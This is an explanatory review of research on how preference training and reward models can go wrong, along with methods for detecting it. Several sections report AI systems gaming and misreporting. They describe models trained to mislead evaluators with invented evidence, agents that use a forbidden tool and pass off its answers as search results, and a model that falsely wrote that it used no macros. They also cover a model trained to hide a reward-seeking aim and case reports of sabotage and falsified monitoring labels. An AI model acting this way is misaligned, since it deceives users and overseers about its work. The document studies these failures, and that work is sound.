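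Sometimes a rater trains the wrong behavior whatever they assume about what they can't see. In another example from the same paper, an agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The second installation prints nothing when it succeeds, unless the agent asks for a long log that the rater dislikes reading. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and the log lowers the reward by 1 point. A rater who gives more than a 30% chance that silence means success trains the agent to skip NumPy, since skipping it is just as silent and can't fail. A less trusting rater trains the agent to print the log. Neither rater trains the best policy, which is to install NumPy without the log.

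### Can developers correct for what raters believe?

If developers knew what raters believed, they could fit the true values $G$ instead of the apparent ones. Lang and colleagues show that the raters' choices would then determine $G$ up to a constant and an "ambiguity", the set of all changes to the step rewards that leave raters' average value for each observation the same.

The ambiguity can be dangerous. A successful driver installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched on error hiding. Say that the rater values a visible success at 3 and thinks there is a 10% chance that hiding was on. The labels then fix only the average:

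$$0.1\,G_{\text{hiding on}}+0.9\,G_{\text{hiding off}}=3.$$

The values 3 and 3 fit, but so do 21 and 1. An agent trained on the second pair would always hide its errors, even though the developer had modelled the rater perfectly.

The NumPy example has no ambiguity. Only one log has two explanations: the agent stopped after Python, or it quietly installed NumPy as well. The steps involved in stopping also occur in episodes that the rater can identify with certainty, so those episodes determine the value of stopping. If that value is 1, and a rater who thinks a quiet installation is 60% likely values the log at 4, the quiet installation must have a value of 6, because 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in what we assume the rater believes cause only small errors in the inferred values.

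Lang and colleagues tested four tiny simulated settings where ordinary RLHF always chose the wrong policy. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three of them. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the labels there were still ambiguous.

Nobody holds a probability for every possible sequence of commands, so Lang and Forré describe the rater's beliefs in terms of features. Suppose a rater values working code at 1 and a security flaw at −5. If the rater misses a flaw in a working program, they value the program at 1. A developer who assumes the rater saw the flaw will conclude that flaws don't matter to the rater. A developer who knows the rater missed it will conclude that the label is no evidence about flaws, so even a reward that favors them still fits. If the rater then spots a flaw in another working program and values that program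 at −4, the second developer can infer that a flaw is worth −5. In general, a developer can recover the rater's values if every possible combination of features is a weighted sum of the combinations the rater believed they saw.

Lang and Forré show that the developer's model of the rater need not be exact, as long as it is flexible enough to represent the rater's true beliefs and values and still leaves no ambiguity. Meeting the first requirement can make the second harder to meet, because a model that covers more possibilities leaves at least as much ambiguity. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested the idea. A practical objection is that someone usually has to find a flaw to know that the rater missed it, and that person could simply tell the rater.

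### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first direct test with people. The test used two tasks where the right answer was known but hard to check quickly. In the first, a model read a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers and argued for it. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a competition-style problem. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

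For the reading task, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general votes on Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest official tests. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

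They then recruited 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the reading answers, with three minutes per answer and the passage available. Ten students who knew Python well judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they were paid more for correct judgements.

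| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the increase. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance.

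Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes when judging the model's work after RLHF, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. Evaluators also used the full three minutes on the reading task for both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so laziness can't explain it either.

The evaluators' comments suggest that the model invented evidence for wrong answers both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was often irrelevant or absurd, and the argument sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented statistics sounded plausible. The programs had become harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests. Wrong programs now often passed all the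 tests an evaluator wrote, whereas earlier ones tended to fail the first test. When the researchers instead used true correctness as the reward, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

The evaluators judged one answer at a time as right or wrong, so the study doesn't measure pairwise choices. The models were small even by 2024 standards. The programming reward simulated a rater who runs only easy tests, and people with an hour per program would presumably have caught more errors.

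### What did the reward model get to see?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 post on the ICLR Blogposts site, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a more serious problem with the reading task. The study's code cut each passage off after about 480 tokens, a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o to check the questions, and it judged that some 86–88% could not be answered from what remained. The reward models didn't see the passage at all, only the question, the two answers and the argument.

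The model therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so persuasion was the only thing training could improve. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the experiment with the Arena reward, but used a newer model (Llama 3.1), asked it to reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. This is strong evidence that the original figures don't show what ordinary RLHF does when the policy and the reward model have the information they need. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. But their paper didn't mention these limits and presented the training as a standard setup.

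The rerun is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. In a further run, they kept the newer model but brought back the shortened passages and the reward model that had no access to them. Accuracy stayed near chance while the reward rose. They count this as an absence of reward hacking because accuracy didn't fall. But one would also expect this result if the arguments were becoming more persuasive, and no one asked people to judge them.

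The programming result is more reliable, but it has flaws too. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. No one has published a corrected run.

Both sets of results fit the model of Lang and colleagues. A reward model that can't see the passage is like a rater who can't see behind the clean screen. The corrected run also shows that honest work can win if the policy can do it and the reward can detect it. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed products trained on user feedback. They dispute how strong the incentive is when paid raters supply the labels.

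### When the consequences come later

A rater who sees everything the model did can still misjudge an answer if its results aren't known yet. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest chatbot says so, and the shopper buys nothing, which is worth 0. A dishonest chatbot claims that one of the televisions has 8K, and the shopper buys it, which is worth −1 because it doesn't meet the requirement. Before the television arrives, a shopper who believes the claim expects the purchase to be worth 1, the value of a television that does meet the requirement, and at a sharpness of 1 would prefer the dishonest chatbot 73% of the time. After it arrives, the same shopper would prefer the honest one 73% of the time.

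Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when feedback comes after the outcome. A chatbot could see the features of three products, which a simulated customer could learn only by asking. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and compared two conversations. In ordinary RLHF, it chose between them as soon as the customer had decided what to buy. In the alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, it first learned how the purchase had turned out. With immediate feedback, simulated satisfaction rose throughout training while the true value of the customers' decisions fell below zero.

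They then had 200 people shop with one of the two trained chatbots. Each person had a requirement to meet, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
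|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying nothing was worth 0, so the people who used the first chatbot would have done better, on average, not to buy anything. Yet people rated the two chatbots almost the same before the outcome. A developer who compared the chatbots in the usual way, at the end of the conversation, would have seen almost no difference between them.

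The outcomes in training were simulated by a language model. This helps even though the model's predictions can be wrong, because the simulator isn't given the conversation. If a chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K, the customer's expectations rise but the simulated outcome stays the same, so the claim earns no reward. Errors in the simulator add noise or bias, but they don't give the chatbot an incentive to mislead.

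The size of the effect should be treated with some caution, because the labels came from a language model and the people in the study chose from a menu of questions with prewritten answers. The shop also already knew the outcome, which was simply whether the product met the requirement. Developers could have told the judge this directly, so much of the benefit may come from the information rather than the timing. People who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase would not have been penalized.

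### Long tasks

When an agent works for hours, the rater doesn't see most of the steps, and the results may take months to appear. A coding agent may leave a security flaw in a payment system that still passes its tests and satisfies the customer, and the harm appears only when someone exploits the flaw. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single simulated outcome may not capture processes with many stages.

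Hindsight is also harder to simulate for an agent than for a shopping chatbot. A simulator can predict how a television purchase turns out without using the chatbot's claims, but predicting what happens to a payment system requires information about what the agent changed. If that information comes from the agent's own summary, a flattering summary will make the forecast too favorable, and hindsight will no longer protect against misleading claims. The simulator would have to use the changed files and the record of commands instead.

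Experiments with small agents suggest that a reward based on visible results can quickly train a model to cheat. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search task and access to a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. Training for task success alone raised use of the tool from under 1% to nearly 100% in all three models tested, and in 5–15% of cases the agents presented the tool's answers as ordinary search results. The full record of each episode contained every call to the tool, but the reward depended only on the answer.

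## Can comparisons show what a model is trying to do?

A rater who could read every command an agent ran and check every claim it made would still see only what the agent did, and the same actions can serve different aims. A preference label depends on the prompt, the two answers and the rater, so if two models give the same answers, equally often, to every prompt that raters compare, they get the same labels whatever produces those answers.

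Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that a model aims to be accurate, and $H_2$ the hypothesis that it aims to please the rater. Once the developer has seen the data $D$, meaning the model's answers and all the labels on them, the odds are

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid D)}{P(H_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_2)}.$$

If both kinds of model would have answered the same way, the last fraction is 1, and even a million labels do not change the odds. This problem is separate from the fact that many reward functions can fit the same labels, because it remains even if the developer knows the right reward.

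### An accurate model and a pleasing one

A model that tries to be accurate and one that tries to please the rater would give the same answers except where the rater is mistaken. Suppose the rater is mistaken on 3% of prompts, and that raters choose the pleasing answer on three quarters of those. If raters split evenly on identical answers, the pleasing model wins 50.75% of all comparisons. A developer would need about 18,000 comparisons to put that result two standard errors above 50%, and it would favour the pleasing model over the accurate one.

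The models' answers are more informative than the raters' labels here. A developer who knows the truth on those prompts can see which model agrees with mistaken users without asking a rater. But the developer needs better information than the raters have, and someone has to choose prompts on which the two models would differ.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

A model can learn the wrong aim even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the title phrase for cases where a system competently pursues an aim that worked well in training but works badly in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training the coin was at the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level.

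Comparisons of training clips would not have corrected this. The agent reached the end in the same clips where it collected the coin, so a rater who cared only about coins would have made the same choices as one who cared only about finishing. Their choices would differ only if the coin were moved away from the end.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates this from ordinary incompetence. An agent that runs expertly to the end of an unfamiliar level has kept its skills but is using them for the wrong purpose, unlike one that falls into a pit because its skills failed to generalise. The distinction matters because the usual remedies for incompetence can backfire. If an agent plans using a model of the world and its own biased estimate of what is rewarding, improving the world model makes it less clumsy but also better at pursuing the wrong thing. A chatbot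 that aims to please would likewise flatter more effectively as it got better at guessing what users believe.

Flattery could also come from goal misspecification, in which the reward fails to capture what developers want. If raters favour answers that agree with them, the reward is wrong and developers need better labels. If the labels are right but no training prompt contained a mistaken user, developers need different prompts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that both problems can occur together. Correcting the labels would then solve only one.

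### Does training on a reward make a model seek reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a model trained to raise a score with an algorithm such as PPO won't necessarily end up wanting a high score, though many people expect it to. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

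In the essay's main example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the action, which is presumably processing about rubbish and bins. Suppose the robot later learns that the button exists. Pressing it would strengthen the robot's tendency to press buttons, but the tendency it has acquired is to tidy up, and that gives it no reason to want to become a button-presser.

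Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If a robot earns a reward for reaching a goal and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people mostly pursue other things. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward, but only if it eventually tries everything, including actions that would destroy it.

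Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 experiments with video clips, disagreed in a reply to the essay. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to score better by choosing actions it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour systems that choose actions for the reward. Incomplete exploration would prevent this only if the reward matched the task perfectly. Lukas Finnveden applied the point to human feedback, where a model can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the human will rate highest. Steve Byrnes took a middle position, arguing that after its early rewards an agent's goal might become the task, the reward or both, and that a clever agent whose goal was the task could deliberately avoid experiences that would change that goal.

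The formula for the ideal policy, applied very roughly to ways of choosing answers, suggests where Christiano and Turner disagree. Suppose a model initially thinks about what the rater would like in one answer out of a thousand, and those answers score 0.3 higher than the rest. At an optimisation pressure of 10, training multiplies their odds by $e^{3}$, or about 20, which raises their share to 2%. At a pressure of 30, their share reaches 89%. Christiano's argument is about the score advantage, which compounds even if it is small, while Turner's is about the initial share, because training can't strengthen thoughts about reward in an agent that never has them. If thinking about the rater leads to the same answers as thinking about the task, the advantage is zero and the share doesn't change.

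The starting share is harder to dismiss for language models, because they have read a great deal about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins, whereas the robot had to discover its button. Turner noted in 2022 that the essay hadn't analysed how starting from a pretrained language model would change things. The range of algorithms the essay's argument covers is also disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to the essay, cites the writer gwern as arguing that many reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target.

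Observed cheating doesn't show what a model is trying to do either. If a coding model writes a program that passes the tests but does nothing else, it may be aiming for a high score, or it may only have learned a shortcut. The table compares three possible aims.

| Situation | Aims to be accurate | Aims to please the rater | Aims at a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater knows the right answer | Gives it | Gives it | Gives it |
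| The rater is mistaken | Corrects them | Agrees | Agrees |
| The reward model overrates chocolate in recipes, and the rater dislikes it | Leaves it out | Leaves it out | Adds it |

Ordinary comparisons mostly fall in the top row. In the bottom row, the rater would reject the chocolate, but can no longer do so once the reward model is finished.

### What can varied tests rule out?

The argument from equal behaviour applies only to prompts on which the models behave the same way, and developers can look for prompts on which they differ. They can move the coin, or ask about facts that users often get wrong. Suppose an accurate model corrects a mistaken user 95% of the time and a pleasing model 20% of the time. Each correction then multiplies the odds that the model being tested is the accurate one by 4.75. Ten corrections in ten independent tests multiply those odds by nearly six million, so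 a developer who first thought the pleasing model a thousand times more likely should change their mind.

This is a good argument that behaviour can be evidence about goals, and a test like this needs no theory of what goes on inside a network. But it only counts against aims that would lead to a different answer. A model that aims to please the best-informed person who might read its answer would also correct the user, so it would pass all ten tests. A model may also behave differently when it believes it is being trained.

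Perhaps a model's aim doesn't matter as long as it behaves well. Someone who gets sound baking advice is no worse off if the model gave it to win approval. Many developers roughly assume this, and the results so far are not bad. Evan Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models seem "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones.

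But good behaviour is enough only if it holds in the situations a model will meet, and nobody can test them all. If an agent sabotages one task in 10,000, a developer who tests 3,000 tasks has a 74% chance of seeing no sabotage. In a million tasks for users, the agent would sabotage about 100. Knowing a model's aim would help developers predict its behaviour in situations they hadn't tested.

If raters compare only chat answers, a model that behaves well in chats but cheats in agentic coding tasks gets the same labels as one that behaves well in both. Whether good behaviour in chats carries over to coding depends on how the network generalises. Wang and colleagues conclude from recent research that exploiting a grader can spread from one task to others. In their account, the model learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and the resulting misbehaviour can survive later safety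 training. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists four case studies from July 2026 in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. These selected cases show that such behaviour occurs, but not how often or whether preference training caused it.

### Reading a model's activations

Developers can also look inside the network. While a model processes text, it represents information as long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a copy of a model to describe an activation $h$ in words, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description $z$ alone. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average error,

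$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat h(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The versions they studied recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

This error can be low even if the description is false or unreadable. The researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries so that the descriptions would start out readable. They then checked whether the copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

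The tool found reasoning about graders that the model's written output didn't contain. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to the script saying it had used none. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations presented this line as a way to mislead a grader. A rater comparing this script with another might notice the false statement but would have to guess whether it was a mistake.

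Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used a simpler test on Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt (background instructions that the user doesn't write) contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although it always gave an odd number when the line was absent. The descriptions showed that the model had registered the rule and suspected a test.

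To check whether this information affected the answer, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations at a single point in the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. So the model's representation of the reward influenced its choice. This is weaker evidence that the model wants reward, because developers also use the system prompt to give instructions, and the model may have read the line as an order to prefer even numbers. Its behaviour on this prompt was also brittle.

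### An audit with a known answer

Such tools are hard to judge on an ordinary model because nobody knows its true aim. Marks and colleagues had therefore built a model with an aim they chose, which was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how this version of Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired the aim. Training began with invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

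Behaviour alone can't show whether the model learned the 47 biases as separate habits or learned one aim that produces all of them. The other five biases could help tell these apart, because a model with only the habits would have no reason to act on biases it had only read about. But an auditor who comes across an odd recipe can't use this test, because they don't have the list of biases.

In the new test, the auditor was an AI agent that questioned the model and used various tools to look for the cause of its odd behaviour. The agent had no access to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent found the hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts when it could read descriptions of the activations, and in under 3% when it couldn't. In a typical success, it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions that linked the choice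 to known reward-model biases.

Sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used on preference data, did not reliably help. They revealed individual biases, such as the one toward chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often found the invented study almost immediately by searching for "reward model". Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from later training and mainly searched that data.

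A 15% success rate is far too low to rely on, though it is a real improvement when the training data contains no clue. The test was also artificial, because the model's aim came from documents, and their written descriptions of it may have made it easier to find. An aim that emerged gradually from millions of small rewards might have no such description. Also, an auditor succeeded by showing that the model knew its odd behaviours were documented reward-model biases. That knowledge is very useful to uncover, but an honest model could know the same fact about itself and disapprove of it.

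### How reliable are these tools?

The descriptions contain false statements at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at several nearby points in the text were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the model's input text. A claim that the model is trying to mislead a grader can't be checked against that text, so the researchers look for support from other methods, such as changing the prompt or the activations. The descriptions also depend on where in the network the activations come from. In the audited model, descriptions of activations from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

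Other tools, such as *LatentQA*, train a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, so a developer can ask whether a model is trying to please a grader. However, the wording of the question can bias the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built tools of this type, rewording the question changed the scores by about 10%, and the tools sometimes invented confident explanations. For a behaviour that developers can already name, a simple classifier may be enough. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and classifiers that detect it in real time, though detecting the signal does not necessarily show what the model is cheating to achieve.

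The tool generates hundreds of tokens to produce a written description of each activation, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript or to use for large-scale monitoring during training.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved away from its long-term attempt to explain networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey argues that as models write down less of their reasoning, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

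## How can one tell whether the reward still tracks what people want?

Developers who can't determine what a model is aiming at can still check whether the score used in training agrees with people's judgements. They usually do this before that training starts. They fit the reward model to some of the preference labels and measure its accuracy on the rest, which is the share of pairs where it gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. Random guessing would get 50%, and Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling* puts the usual maximum at 60–75%.

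An accuracy of 70% isn't necessarily bad, because if raters split 75–25 on every pair, even perfect scores would match only 75% of the labels. The bigger problem is that accuracy averages over the held-out answers, while training moves the policy towards the few answers that score unusually high. The earlier example of overoptimisation had a good answer, a fair one, and a hack that the base policy gave 2% of the time. The reward model in that example correctly ranks the good answer above the fair one but wrongly ranks the hack above both. The table shows its accuracy on pairs of different answers drawn from best-of-N.

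| Draws N | Share of hacks | Average true quality | Accuracy on these answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 | 92% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.81 | 82% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 | 41% |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 | 0% |

The reward model is the same in every row. Its accuracy falls because the fair answers disappear, and the only comparison it gets right involves them. A developer who checked its accuracy only on the base policy's answers would see 92%. Checking again at four draws would show accuracy below 50% while quality was still at its peak, early enough to stop before quality fell.

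Lambert and Calandra called this kind of gap objective mismatch. They took the term from robotics and control, where an agent plans using learned predictions of its surroundings, and better predictions don't always produce better actions. In RLHF, developers fit the reward model to agree with labels, train the policy to raise the score, and judge the finished model with separate tests. No equation connects the three, but developers commonly assumed that a model was improving as long as its reward was rising. One of the paper's examples is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. The paper was a position paper, and others have since measured the gap.

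### Do benchmark scores predict the results of training?

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, measures accuracy on a fixed set of pairs. By 2024 it no longer helped developers choose among the best reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, higher scores on the benchmark went with worse results after RLHF. Developers may have tuned their reward models to the benchmark, which would be another case of Goodhart's law.

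*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. The wrong answers contain factual errors, break a precise instruction such as avoiding the letter "u", or go off topic. Another set contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the reward model scores "red" and "green" about equally and both above any wrong answer. Reward models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original.

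Malik and colleagues then had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers, a method called best-of-N, to questions from seven other tests, mostly of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and following instructions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87, which is high enough for the score to be useful for best-of-N.

For PPO, the benchmark was much less informative. The researchers trained the same policy with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on their tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of data averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version, so the benchmark could identify bad reward models but couldn't rank the decent ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced poor policies. The trained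 policy was often much worse if the reward model had been built from a different starting model than the policy, whatever its benchmark score. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. Their tests mostly have checkable answers, so even the good result for best-of-N is weak evidence about flattery or tone.

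How much can two equally accurate reward models differ in their effects? Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models from the same network by flipping different shares of the training labels. Each took a turn as the gold standard with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they calculated

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)},$$

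where $J$ is a policy's average gold reward. The ratio is 1 if training on the proxy gained as much as training on the gold standard, 0 if it gained nothing, and negative if it did harm.

Accuracy correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. In a straight-line fit, a correlation of 0.64 accounts for only about 41% of the variation, and proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies. As in the earlier experiments on overoptimisation, the gold standard was a reward model. The PPO runs had no drift penalty, which probably made the outcomes more varied.

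The most useful finding is that the best pairs to test depend on the optimization method. Accuracy predicted the outcome best on pairs of middling and poor answers for best-of-N, and on pairs of top and middling answers for PPO. PPO pushes the policy further, so errors near the top matter more, as in the example with the hack. Using test answers from the policy's own starting model didn't consistently improve the prediction.

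### When the order is right but the scores are too close

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be a poor guide for training. By the covariance rule from an earlier section, light training changes average true quality $g$ by about

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_0(g,r)=\beta\,\rho\,s_g\,s_r,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between quality and score, and $s_g$ and $s_r$ are their standard deviations over the base policy's answers. Accuracy gives a rough idea of $\rho$ but none of $s_r$. In the bread example, a gap of 1.10 raised A's share from 50% to 75% at $\beta=1$. With a gap of 0.011, the order is the same and A's share rises to only 50.3%.

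A developer could multiply all the scores by 100. But scores may be tightly bunched on some prompts and widely spread on others, and no single multiplier suits both. (GRPO rescales each prompt separately, at the cost of magnifying differences that may mean nothing.)

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the reward model's scores. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. This holds for any measure of reward, including the true one, however accurate the reward model is.

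They tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. The table shows three of the six proxies and the true reward, all adjusted to a common scale.

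| Source of the reward | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one learned proxy improved quality more than the true reward itself did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six proxies, one of which was deliberately built to be accurate and slow, so the negative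 correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule. With longer training, the learned proxies stopped improving true quality sooner than the true reward did and could begin to reduce it. A wide spread of scores makes training fast, but accuracy still affects how long training keeps improving quality.

The spread of scores also depends on the policy, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical answers and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues found that different policies did best with different public reward models. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues saw poor results when the reward model and the policy had different origins.

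Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. This is true for best-of-N, where Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. The argument fails for training by gradient steps, because the size of the gaps between rewards determines how quickly the policy changes.

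Accuracy also treats every ranking error alike. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors are harmless and others even help. In their simplest case, each gradient step changes an answer's log-probability, before rescaling, in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score. Suppose a policy gives a poor answer worth 0 60% of the time, a mediocre one worth 0.8 39% of the time, and an excellent one worth 1 only 1% of the time. With correct scores, the average is 0.32 and the push on the mediocre answer is about 27 times as strong as the push on the excellent one. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost always and may stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer gains. Quality improves more slowly at first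 but gets close to 1 sooner.

Errors on answers that score below the average usually do little harm, because training makes those answers rarer anyway. Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on very rare answers have little effect. The proof covers a fixed amount of training, and the longer the training, the rarer the answers have to be, so it doesn't rule out the earlier example of the invented astronaut quotation. When the researchers weighted ranking errors by how much harm they were expected to do, the resulting measure usually predicted the outcome of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

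### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Some reward models are language models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer, which gives developers something to check besides the choice. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks differed by less than a percentage point, and then used each to train the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

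The reasons differed much more than the choices. In one example, a user says their presentation went terribly, and the AI rater correctly chooses a sympathetic answer over a clinical one, but its reason is that the sympathetic answer has bullet points. Depending on the benchmark, 37–62% of RRM-32B's correct choices had reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 20–40% for Qwen3-14B. A policy trained on such choices could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

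This is a plausible explanation for the collapse, but comparing two AI raters can't establish it. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the raters' reasons matched them, and it was also the best AI rater by this measure. The reason a rater writes down may also differ from what determined its choice.

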